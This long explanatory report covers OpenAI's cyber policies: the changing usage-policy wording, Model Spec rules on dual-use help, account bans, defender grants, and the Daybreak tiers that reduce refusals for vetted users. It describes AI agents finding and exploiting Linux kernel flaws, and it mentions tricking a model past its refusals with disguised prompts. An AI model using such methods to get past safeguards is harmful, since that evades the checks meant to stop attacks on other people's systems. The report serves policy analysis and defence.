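# OpenAI's policy on offensive security help and trusted access for defenders

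## What OpenAI's written rules say about malware and hacking

Offensive security is the practice of finding weaknesses in a computer system by attacking it with the owner's permission. A common form is the penetration test. For example, a hospital might hire a testing firm and sign a document listing which servers the testers may attack, by what methods and on which dates. The testers try to break in as a criminal would, then report how they got in so the hospital can fix the weaknesses. Some customers of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, do this work. Others break into systems without permission, and both groups ask OpenAI's models for much the same help.

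People who ask for hacking help often want an exploit, which is code or a method that turns a software flaw into unauthorized access or control. A proof of concept is a minimal exploit that shows a flaw is real, for instance by making a server run one harmless command. A defender uses it to find out whether a server is vulnerable or whether a patch works. An intruder can replace the harmless command in the same file with one that steals data. The stakes are highest with a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and that has no fix yet. A published flaw usually has a fix, but many owners are slow to install it. Requests for such code are dual-use, meaning that they can serve a defender or an attacker equally, depending on who asks and why.

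OpenAI publishes rules for its customers, trains its models to refuse some requests, and runs automated filters around the models (system-level safeguards) that flag or block requests and answers. Since February 2026 it has also eased restrictions for verified defenders through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products.

OpenAI's written rules are in three documents. As OpenAI explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the usage policies cover what people may do with its products, the Model Spec covers how its models should behave, and the Preparedness Framework covers capabilities that could cause severe harm.

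### The High and Critical ratings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the terms High and Critical to rate what a model can do. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, either by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. A model reaches the higher level, Critical, if it can use tools to develop working zero-day exploits of every severity level in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

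A High rating requires OpenAI to have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. At Critical, OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate. The harm it has in mind is thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. It had rated the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol as High. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was by then preparing another version of the framework.

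The ratings matter to ordinary penetration testers because a High rating triggers safeguards that apply to every customer, regardless of what the usage policies allow that customer to do.

### From "malware" to "another's system"

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) distinguishes between restrictions on the content people generate with a model and restrictions on the purposes they use it for. It adds that developers make usage policies legally binding through their terms of service or licences. OpenAI's rule on hacking began as a restriction on content. In February 2023, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) listed "Generation of malware" as a disallowed use, a phrase that leaves unclear whether code for an agreed test counts. The same list separately banned "Illegal activity", which already ruled out breaking into a stranger's server.

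On January 10, 2024, OpenAI rewrote the list and replaced the malware entry with an example under a broader rule against harming yourself or others. According to the copy at WiredWhite, users were not to engage in "unauthorized activities that violate the security of any service or system". The test became whether the activity was authorized, rather than what kind of code was involved. It is less clear whether OpenAI meant to loosen its restrictions. Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, read the new universal rules as the old restrictions rephrased with added examples, and OpenAI wrote in its changelog that it aimed to make the rules clearer and give more guidance for particular services.

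The wording changed again on October 29, 2025. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property", and give "malicious or abusive cyber activity" as an instance. The same clause stands word for word in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, 2026. That revision dealt with training rival models, children, high-stakes decisions, national security and companies that resell model access, according to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). (Third-party trackers are unreliable here. ConductAtlas, for one, describes a ban on developing "cyberweapons", a word that does not occur in the official text.)

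OpenAI seems to have moved from banning a kind of output to banning harm to systems one has no permission to touch, which would mean that authorized testing is not forbidden as such. This reading is mostly right, but the text does not fully support it, because OpenAI dropped the word "unauthorized" in October 2025. A strict reader could conclude that a paid, consensual penetration test breaks the rule, since the tester's client is "another" and a successful test compromises the client's system. The phrase "malicious or abusive" favors the lenient reading, but it follows "including", so grammatically it illustrates the ban without limiting it.

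That strict reading is very hard to reconcile with what OpenAI sells. On its help page for Daybreak, OpenAI offers a tool that supports authorized security assessments, and customers who use it must still follow the usage policies. If the strict reading were correct, OpenAI would be selling a product whose main purpose its own policies prohibit. The lenient reading therefore holds, but the evidence for it comes as much from the product as from the wording of the clause.

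### One request under three wordings

Suppose the hospital's testers find a server running software with a published flaw. A fix came out two months ago and nobody installed it. They ask the model for a proof of concept that runs one harmless command, to show the hospital's managers that the danger is real.

Under the 2023 wording, the outcome depends on whether the script is malware. In ordinary usage it probably is not, since it does no damage, but changing a few lines would make it malware. The hospital's consent has no obvious bearing on that question, so an intruder asking for the same script would get the same answer under the malware entry. Only the entry on illegal activity would distinguish the two requests.

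The January 2024 wording allows testers to use the code because they have permission, but prohibits an intruder from using the same code without it. A researcher who runs the code only against a copy of the software on their own laptop also complies, because this doesn't affect anyone else's security.

In November 2026, the researcher with the laptop is still the easiest case, because they touched nobody else's system. The intruder clearly violates the clause. The hospital's testers also comply, if the clause is read in light of what OpenAI sells. They would lose that defence if they moved from the agreed server into a payroll database that was out of scope.

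### Safeguards, uninvited tests and exceptions

A security professional doing legitimate work can still break two other rules in the November 2026 policies. One prohibits "circumventing our safeguards". If the model refuses to write the hospital script and a tester uses a disguised prompt to trick it into complying, the tester has broken this rule even though the hospital agreed to everything. The January 2024 version had an exception for red-teamers (people who attack an AI system to find its faults) and researchers, but the current rule has no exceptions.

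The other entry prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", which OpenAI does not define there. It most likely refers to probing OpenAI's own models without an invitation, since it sits next to the entry on safeguards. Read literally, it could also cover a researcher who uses ChatGPT to examine a third party's product without being asked. Much useful vulnerability research starts that way, so the ambiguity does some harm.

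The 2026 text also has a paragraph, absent from the 2025 text, that lets OpenAI grant exceptions to particular partners case by case. OpenAI considers who the partner is, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments, and an exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. OpenAI gives national security and law enforcement work as its example. If the lenient reading is correct, an ordinary penetration tester should not need an exception, because the policy does not prohibit the work. The tester may still need approved access to a model that refuses less.

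People who get approved access must accept a more precise rule, which OpenAI calls its Cyber Abuse Policy. On the Daybreak help page OpenAI defines cyber abuse as "the compromise of the integrity, confidentiality, or availability of an information system". In plainer terms, that means altering data, reading it without a right to, or knocking a system offline. Dual-use work falls under the definition on any of these grounds:

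- the person acts with malicious intent, which would catch an employee who abuses a genuine testing assignment;
- the person has no proper authorization;
- the person has authorization but goes beyond it, like the testers who wander into the payroll database.

Approved Daybreak users may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. This rule brings back the idea of authorization, which the general clause dropped in 2025, and adds a limit on scope, which no version of the general clause mentions. It is OpenAI's clearest statement of what security work it allows, and it would be more useful in the general policies, where people without Daybreak access would also see it.

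### What the Model Spec has the model do

OpenAI's Model Spec, last revised on October 29, 2026, covers whether the model should answer a request, which is a separate question from whether a customer may make it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents a version reorganized around five values, including harm minimization. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes that value as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. The more detailed rules in the October 2025 edition are therefore a reasonable guide to how the model should handle a security request, though some may have changed in the rewrite.

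OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists the creation of cyber weapons among the severe harms that OpenAI's models should never facilitate. Under its rule on information hazards, which covers less extreme cases, the model should not give detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property. When information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts without step-by-step instructions. Neither users nor developers can override this rule, and OpenAI allows no "good cause" exception, even for legitimate research.

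Under a companion rule on intent, the model should refuse if a user reveals an illicit purpose, even where it would have given the same information in another context. If the purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids helping, it should assume the best and comply. It should never decide whether to refuse by questioning users about their intentions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shopkeeper asks about common shoplifting methods. The model should list them without detailed instructions, although a thief could learn something from the list. OpenAI regards a thief's use of the list as misuse by a human, which it can punish through the person's account, and not as misbehaviour by the model.

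Pasting the signed contract into the chat does not help the hospital's testers much, because the model cannot verify it and the rule on information hazards makes no exception for it. The general rules do not settle whether a working but harmless script for an already patched flaw counts as actionable steps towards harm or as ordinary programming. If it counts as actionable steps, the model should explain the flaw, name the affected versions and point to the fix, but withhold the code. If it counts as ordinary programming, the model should write the script without asking questions. OpenAI acknowledged that it was still looking for the right balance on dual-use information.

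The testers could get more help if they already had an exploit. OpenAI lets the model summarize, translate, classify or otherwise analyse restricted material that the user supplies, because it reasons that this adds little risk. A defender could paste in a suspicious script and ask what it does. The model should not fill in missing parts, or correct instructions meant for a harmful purpose. These rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that its production models did not yet fully match the Spec.

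### Banning accounts for malware work

Whether the usage policies allow security work depends on whether the user has permission to do it, which the model cannot check. OpenAI checks outside the conversation, by approving some customers in advance and banning others later.

A case from October 2025 shows how the bans work. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose operators wrote mainly in Korean and were working on malware and command-and-control, the channel an intruder uses to control infected machines. Each account seems to have kept to one narrow job, such as converting Chrome extensions for Apple's Safari browser or setting up VPNs on Windows servers. Many of the requests fell into what OpenAI called the "gray zone" of dual-use activity, and could as easily have come from someone debugging software or building a browser add-on.

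Other requests were harder to see as innocent. The operators worked on scripts to extract saved passwords and cookies from browsers, on ways to run code in memory, and on imitations of the reCAPTCHA pages that websites use to screen out bots. They also drafted phishing emails in Korean that posed as messages from government bodies or financial firms. Many of the accounts were active in the same narrow time windows. The activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions described in a report by the security company Trellix. OpenAI disabled all the accounts and shared technical indicators with partners. It noted similarities to North Korean hackers but did not attribute the operation to them. It found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in the Trellix report or had given the operators abilities beyond what was publicly available.

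Apart from the phishing emails, a penetration tester could plausibly have sent almost any of these requests. Password extraction and in-memory execution are standard parts of an authorized attack. OpenAI identified the operators by a combination of coordinated accounts, phishing lures, and a match with an outside investigation. This fits a policy about harm to other people's systems better than one about types of code, and OpenAI was enforcing it this way before the October 2025 wording took effect. A tester also cannot tell from the rules alone which pattern of innocent requests might look suspicious, because OpenAI described the signals it noticed in this case but gave no threshold for a ban.

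*Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) states that OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. That figure includes scams and covert influence operations as well as hacking. Customers who think OpenAI has banned them by mistake can appeal.

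## OpenAI's case for giving defenders cyber capability, and the grants behind it

Banning accounts takes help away from attackers. OpenAI has also tried to strengthen defenders, first with small research grants and later with much larger amounts of credit for using its models.

### The 2023 grant fund

OpenAI launched the Cybersecurity Grant Program with $1 million. The *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) are dated June 1, 2023, about four months after OpenAI's usage policies listed malware as a disallowed use. OpenAI offered the money in increments of $10,000, as direct funding, API credits (prepaid use of its models through other software) or an equivalent. It strongly preferred practical tools and methods, wanted results that the public could use, and would not consider "offensive-security projects". Its suggested projects included patching flaws automatically, sorting security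 alerts, building decoy systems to trap intruders, and moving old code to languages that prevent memory errors.

The same exclusion appears in OpenAI's later *Cybersecurity Grant Program application*. The form is undated, but it must be from after mid-2024, because it mentions thousands of past applications and OpenAI had counted only about 600 by then. OpenAI seems to have applied the exclusion loosely, though, since it funded research on attacking. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) lists eight funded projects, including one at MIT on automating red-teaming with a model that plans a step, acts and reports back. The MIT group also studied how AI agents do in capture-the-flag exercises, where players break into deliberately vulnerable systems. OpenAI probably meant to exclude projects whose product is an attack tool, but the announcement did not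 define the term.

Two of the eight projects had produced something by June 2024. Mithril Security had published code and a white paper on running AI models inside protected hardware, so that not even the provider's administrators can see a customer's data. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, an individual grantee, had built a workshop and a free starter kit and used them to train people including investigators of atrocity crimes. The other six projects were still under way. For example, David Wagner's lab at Berkeley was working on defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, and a Boston University team was trying to make models better at detecting and fixing vulnerable code.

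OpenAI mostly described what these groups were attempting and gave no measured results, so it's hard to tell how much the first million dollars improved anyone's security. Three of the eight projects were about protecting AI systems, which is useful but does little to protect a hospital with an unpatched server.

### From $1 million to $1 billion

In February 2026 OpenAI committed ten times the original sum, all of it in API credits. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) invited applications from teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws in critical infrastructure or open-source software. This requirement favoured established security firms over the students and lone researchers of the first round. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), the first recipients included Socket and Semgrep, which deal with the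 risks of using other people's code, and the vulnerability researchers Calif and Trail of Bits. Calif later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write proof-of-concept exploits for flaws in the FreeBSD operating system. So by 2026, despite what its form said about offensive projects, the programme was supporting firms that write exploits as part of their defensive work.

The largest commitment came on September 3, 2026. In OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the company promised $1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access, training, technical support and partnerships, and aimed for defenders to use it up within six months. It gave priority to US organizations with few security staff:

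- water, wastewater and electricity operators;
- state and local governments;
- community and regional banks;
- nonprofits and open-source maintainers, the people who look after a public codebase.

OpenAI planned to extend the offer to partner countries within weeks. Applicants fill in OpenAI's form *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, which says that expressing interest does not guarantee funding or access to a model.

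OpenAI is providing the $1 billion in kind, not in cash. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes the commitment as credits, access and training, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes it as credit against OpenAI's own products. A dollar of credit may cost OpenAI much less than a dollar to provide, so the headline figure probably overstates what the company gives up. A water utility whose main problem is having only one overworked engineer also can't use credits to hire a second, although the training and technical support should help a bit.

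OpenAI also has a commercial reason to get defenders used to its products. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the company sees security as an important way to increase enterprise sales, and that it hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry. Gartner, a market research firm, put worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity at $51.3 billion for 2026, nearly double the year before. This commercial motive doesn't make OpenAI's argument for defender access wrong, but it is a reason to assess the argument itself rather than the size of the donation.

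### The argument for putting defenders first

In 2023 OpenAI started from an old saying in security: defenders must be right every time, while attackers need to be right only once. Its answer then was that defenders can coordinate. By 2026 its answer had become mainly about time, and in outline it goes like this:

1. Models that are good at hacking will soon be widely available from several providers, including as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the provider's supervision.
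2. Many security requests are dual-use, so their wording does not reveal the user's intent.
3. Restrictions that treat all such requests alike get in the way of legitimate work.
4. Defenders should therefore get strong models first, while they still have a lead.

In a post of December 10, 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models might produce zero-day exploits against protected systems, according to a summary by the news site Parameter. Its models' success rate on a set of cybersecurity challenges had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. The same post promoted Aardvark, a tool that scans code for flaws and recommends patches. Most of OpenAI's posts on the subject since then have also combined a warning about attackers with an offer to defenders.

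The point about intent comes from OpenAI's February 2026 post, which gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The request could come from a developer about to patch the code or from a thief who has a copy of someone else's. OpenAI concluded that restrictions had historically hindered people acting in good faith. In August, it acknowledged in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its own safeguards for screening security requests can also block legitimate defensive work.

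OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published in April, makes the argument most fully: risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model, and no central authority should decide who gets to defend themselves. The action plan *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* followed about two weeks later. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the plan's aim as "democratizing AI-powered defense". By September OpenAI was predicting that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months, and calling the time left before then a "defender's window".

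The claim that intent is unreadable is plainly right, but it means that a policy of refusing everyone would fail defenders, while a policy of helping everyone would also help attackers. Putting defenders first therefore depends on OpenAI's checks outside the conversation, and even with those checks, some access will reach the wrong people. In August OpenAI conceded that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks from misuse and misalignment, but judged that the benefit to defenders outweighed them.

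OpenAI's case depends more on the claim that capability is spreading, because if the company could expect to keep these skills to itself, it might do better to release them to nobody. Shao reported that Anthropic and Google also give vetted defenders access to capabilities that their public models may block. OpenAI therefore has no monopoly, but attackers may still lack equivalent tools, since those companies restrict access too. Better evidence comes from cases where two groups found the same flaw. OpenAI's October 2026 update *Patch the Planet* described critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Calif found a critical flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol, and the security company Wiz independently found and reported the same problems. Since two defensive teams could do this separately, attackers probably could too.

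A lead of a few months helps defenders only if they turn it into fixes that people install. Most of the disagreement about OpenAI's strategy is over whether defenders can do this.

### What the models found in Linux and Firefox

OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers, suggests that nobody should count on models finding and fixing flaws more readily than they exploit them. Such a difference would favour defenders even if everyone had the same model.

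In October 2026 OpenAI used a system of AI agents, running on the then unreleased GPT-6 Cyber, to search part of the kernel for local privilege escalation flaws. These flaws let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it (root access). An intruder needs some access to the machine before they can use such a flaw, but that access is common. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports 948 validated flaws of this kind, with generated patches, for $1.2 million in API costs.

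*ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026), a summary by the user gagarin0 on a Russian Linux site, describes each stage of the run. The agents examined 5,034 suspicious places in about 2.8 million lines of code, roughly 7% of the kernel. They flagged 2,308 potential flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them in an isolated environment. They then wrote 1,169 working privilege escalation exploits for 948 distinct flaws and tested them on an ordinary desktop version of Linux with standard protections on. In a sample of 166 exploits, the researchers found at least ten techniques new to experts. According to Shao, 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown.

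So the system could exploit more than half of the flaws it could reproduce. In July a similar system running GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 flaws for about $514,000. Spending has more than doubled since then, which explains part of the increase, but the cost per exploited flaw also fell, from about $3,100 to the $1,280 reported in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026). A moderately successful criminal gang could afford that. The results therefore support OpenAI's warning at least as much as its optimism, because an attacker with a comparable model would need only one of the 948 flaws that defenders now have to fix.

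GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) adds that the model showed 30 known issues to be worse than people had thought, and that Mozilla began merging fixes soon after receiving the reports. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), OpenAI supplied suggested fixes along with the flaws, and Mozilla was distributing updates by November 7.

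An earlier Firefox flaw is perhaps the best evidence for putting defenders first. OpenAI found it with GPT-5.5 during safety evaluations, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest where researchers win prizes for demonstrating exploits. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, and nobody broke into the browser at the contest. Several teams had apparently been relying on the same flaw. The patch made working exploits useless to people who already had them, which OpenAI hopes will happen on a larger scale.

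### Repair as the bottleneck

Mozilla has paid engineers and can push an update to its users quickly. Much other software has neither advantage, so a common objection to OpenAI's approach is that defenders already know of more flaws than they can fix. A model that finds a thousand more may only add to volunteers' workload, while every report and draft patch could alert an attacker.

In *Daybreak* (June 2026), OpenAI wrote that the bottleneck had moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them, and that reports alone protect nobody. It cited research from the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year.

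Most of the flaws found in the Linux campaign were still unfixed when OpenAI finished the study. According to gagarin0's summary, 61 of them (about 6%) had fixes in the main version of the kernel and 43 had fixes in preparation, counting work by other people. Another 299 were under public discussion, which helps maintainers but also shows attackers where to look. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) is easy to misread because the agents wrote a patch for every flaw, but a patch protects users only after the maintainers accept it and users install it. OpenAI had sent the maintainers hundreds of reports and patches, the most critical first, and was checking the rest before sending them.

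It has reason to check, because research cited by The Hacker News (2026) showed that models such as GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 can fail to fix a vulnerability completely, or introduce a new one while fixing it. Newer models may do better, but maintainers still have to read the patches they receive, and the $1,280 doesn't include their time.

OpenAI's main reply to the objection is Patch the Planet, a project it launched with Trail of Bits in June 2026. Engineers first ask a project's maintainers what help they want. The engineers then look for flaws with OpenAI's models, reproduce each finding by hand, remove duplicates, reassess severity and write patches in the form the maintainers prefer. The maintainers decide which patches to accept. OpenAI says engineers have to check the findings because its models produce many false positives, which would otherwise add to the maintainers'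 backlog. But the models can also save time, as when Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a fuzzing lab in less than a day. Such a lab bombards software with malformed input to make it fail, and Trail of Bits estimated that building the same one by hand would take at least several weeks.

The latest overall figures are on a product page, OpenAI's *Daybreak*, and date from about August 2026:

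| Patch the Planet | Count | Share of issues |
|---|---|---|
| Issues identified | 858 | 100% |
| Patches produced | 263 | 31% |
| Patches accepted by maintainers | 143 | 17% |

The 17% probably understates the project's progress. Some of the 858 issues will turn out to be false alarms or duplicates, others were only weeks old, and one patch can fix several issues. Maintainers had accepted more than half of the project's patches, which suggests that the patches were decent and that the main delay came earlier, in confirming flaws and writing fixes. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) describes a Patch the Planet audit that confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, software for running AI agents. OpenClaw's developers repaired every issue they could act on.

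By June, OpenAI's code-scanning product, Codex Security, had scanned more than 30,000 codebases, and OpenAI's software had automatically counted over 500,000 findings as fixed. Human reviewers had marked only about 70,000 findings as fixed. In April, OpenAI had credited the product with contributing to about 3,000 fixes of critical or high-severity flaws, so most of the 500,000 findings are presumably minor.

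The repair objection correctly identifies the shortage, but it doesn't show that defenders would be better off without the models. Maintainers who decline them will still face attackers who use similar ones, and will know less about the flaws in their own software. The objection does count against treating the discovery of flaws as protection, or credits as a substitute for people. OpenAI's $17 million commitment to open-source security, which includes direct support as well as API credits, comes closer to providing what maintainers lack than most of the $1 billion does.

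A fix only helps once someone installs it, so finding more bugs would not have helped the hospital that had not installed its patch. OpenAI has done some work on getting fixes in place. After attacks on US water systems in 2026, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. Staff used these to review configurations, develop patches and confirm that the fixes worked while the water kept running. OpenAI did not say how many systems they repaired.

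## Who gets approved access, on what conditions, and objections to OpenAI choosing

To put defenders first, OpenAI has to decide who counts as one. An independent bug hunter looks for flaws in the products of companies that pay for such reports. A bank's internal attack-testing team attacks the bank's own systems with management's permission. Both do legitimate offensive work, but by late November 2026 the bank could apply for models that the bug hunter could not.

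### From an invite-only pilot to Blue and Red

OpenAI first promised a trusted access programme on December 10, 2025, in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). The company proposed tiers of access for people working on cyberdefence and admitted that it had not yet worked out which capabilities needed restricting. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) described an invite-only pilot for individual security professionals with a record of disclosing flaws responsibly and for organizations with a clear professional use.

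Trusted Access for Cyber launched on February 5, 2026. It let individuals complete an automated identity check to get fewer blocks on security work, while OpenAI kept its more permissive models invite-only. In April, OpenAI announced it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added tiers, the highest of which included GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that could examine compiled software without the source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

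In May OpenAI launched Daybreak and released GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. On August 10 it reorganized access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offered general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level safeguards on security requests, and Daybreak Red added the specialized Cyber models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, at first only to selected Red customers. It plans to extend access to all Red customers, according to Bot Mutiny.

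### From the application to a working model

The bug hunter applies alone and must be at least 18, have a paid plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers Daybreak. Before the identity check can start, they must also register a physical security key and turn on Advanced Account Security, which OpenAI says disables passwords and emailed sign-in codes. If OpenAI approves the application, they get Blue.

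The bank's route is longer, and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets it out in stages:

1. An administrator submits a form about the bank, its security work and the OpenAI workspace it wants to use. Any employee can start the form, but only an administrator can submit it.
2. Persona, an identity-checking company, emails the bank's contact to verify the business.
3. OpenAI runs its own checks and decides whether the bank is eligible for Blue, Red or both.
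4. The bank's administrators switch Daybreak on for chosen staff in ChatGPT and Codex. If the team also uses the API, they must enable it separately for a specific project there.
5. Staff who sign in to Codex through ChatGPT turn on a Daybreak toggle before making a request. For most newer models, a program calling the API has to name the tier in the request.

After approval, a team still has to switch access on, because every switch is off by default. Until it does, it gets the same refusals as any other customer. To test the setup, OpenAI suggests asking for a proof of concept for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. If the setup works, the model builds a local demonstration showing that the exploit works on the vulnerable version and fails on the patched one.

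OpenAI lists the factors it considers: identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. Buying something from OpenAI does not guarantee approval. In late November its help page gave these entitlements:

| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
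| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

(The older GPT-5.5-Cyber remains open only to customers who already had it, and OpenAI will remove it from the API in February 2027.)

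Blue therefore no longer eases restrictions on OpenAI's newest general models. The exception in the table is for Blue users whose organization also has Red approval, so it could help a junior analyst at the bank but not the bug hunter. The bug hunter can use GPT-6.2 Astra like anyone else, but has to go back to GPT-6 Sol for fewer refusals. OpenAI says it is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. It has not explained the delay, but Astra's possible Critical rating is a likely reason.

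Individuals also have less access to Red than before. In August, OpenAI wrote that both tiers were available to "approved individuals" and organizations. By late November it was offering Red only to businesses and enterprises. Some individuals may have it as an exception, but individuals cannot apply for one. A bug hunter who has found twenty critical flaws would now have to join or set up a company to get Red, whereas OpenAI's original pilot would have counted that record in their favour.

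### What the conditions can establish

Approved users accept several conditions, and most of them are evidence about who is asking:

| Condition | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check on an individual | A real adult is applying | What they intend to do |
| Business check on an organization | The bank exists and has a responsible contact | Whether each employee is honest |
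| Hardware key, or single sign-on for organizations | The person signing in holds the right key or staff account | Whether that person is misusing it |
| Approved network addresses, required by default for GPT-6 Cyber through the API | The request came through the bank's network | Whether the bank agreed to this particular test |
| Promise to attack only authorized systems | The user knew the rule | Whether the permission exists |
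| Monitoring | What the user asked for, and any pattern over time | Whether the target's owner consented |

The account-security conditions mainly protect against credential theft. The bug hunter's account no longer has a password to steal, and a stolen API key should be useless outside the bank's network. OpenAI has tightened these rules in steps. Individuals using its most permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security from June 1, 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that every individual in Daybreak would need a hardware key from September 1, but it later gave existing users until October 1.

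Verifying a user's identity does not prove their intent, but it makes a ban harder to evade. Someone banned under their real name will find it harder to return than someone who signed up with a throwaway email address. This should deter a bug hunter from selling exploits to criminals, but it won't stop someone willing to take the risk, or a bank employee who expects the bank to be blamed. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, acknowledges that these measures will not prevent all misuse.

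Monitoring is the one condition that covers what people do after approval. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes automated detection during use, followed by checks against threat intelligence to spot known attackers or hijacked accounts. OpenAI can respond by cutting someone's quota, making them sign in again, moving them to a lower tier or removing access. All of this depends on OpenAI being able to see the requests. In April it warned that permissive models might come with limits on Zero Data Retention, under which it does not keep a customer's data. Daybreak approval does not include Zero Data Retention. A bank that has Zero Data Retention and wants GPT-6 Cyber through the API must generally also set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

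### Permission to test, and work for clients

Daybreak users need permission for whatever they test. The bank's team can show authorization from the bank. The bug hunter usually relies on the published rules of a bug bounty programme, a company's standing offer to pay for reports, and those rules often exclude certain servers or techniques. OpenAI can't see either permission unless the user provides it. The identity check would remain valid even if the bug hunter strayed from a company's test site to its live payment system.

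The ban on using Daybreak for outside customers is harder to interpret. OpenAI's onboarding guide limits access to internal security work and rules out "externally offered security services". Taken literally, that would exclude the outside firm hired to test the hospital, even with the hospital's signed permission. But the main help page allows users to work on systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization. OpenAI also quoted SpecterOps, a firm that sells attack testing, as a satisfied early user of GPT-5.6-Cyber.

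The rule probably targets firms that pass their clients' requests through Daybreak or build it into a product, rather than testers who use it themselves on a client's systems. OpenAI sends companies with external services to a separate Daybreak Partner Program. But a small testing firm that reads the onboarding guide could reasonably conclude that its whole business is ineligible, and OpenAI could fix this by adding a sentence.

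### AI companies as gatekeepers

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* raises the broader objection that security companies, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also depend on access to models, and a couple of AI companies decide who gets it. Organizations had spent two months lobbying OpenAI's rival Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws and that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. Axios added that selective access lets both companies make money from capabilities they consider too risky for general release.

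The bank would survive a rejection because it can still hire human testers, but a security vendor might not if its competitors were approved. OpenAI also sells security tools, so some of the firms it vets are potential rivals. There is no evidence that it has rejected anyone for being a rival, but an outsider would struggle to find out if it had.

OpenAI's reply, from its April announcement, is that it uses "clear, objective criteria and methods", such as identity verification, instead of deciding arbitrarily or centrally who may defend themselves. It says it will automate these checks over time.

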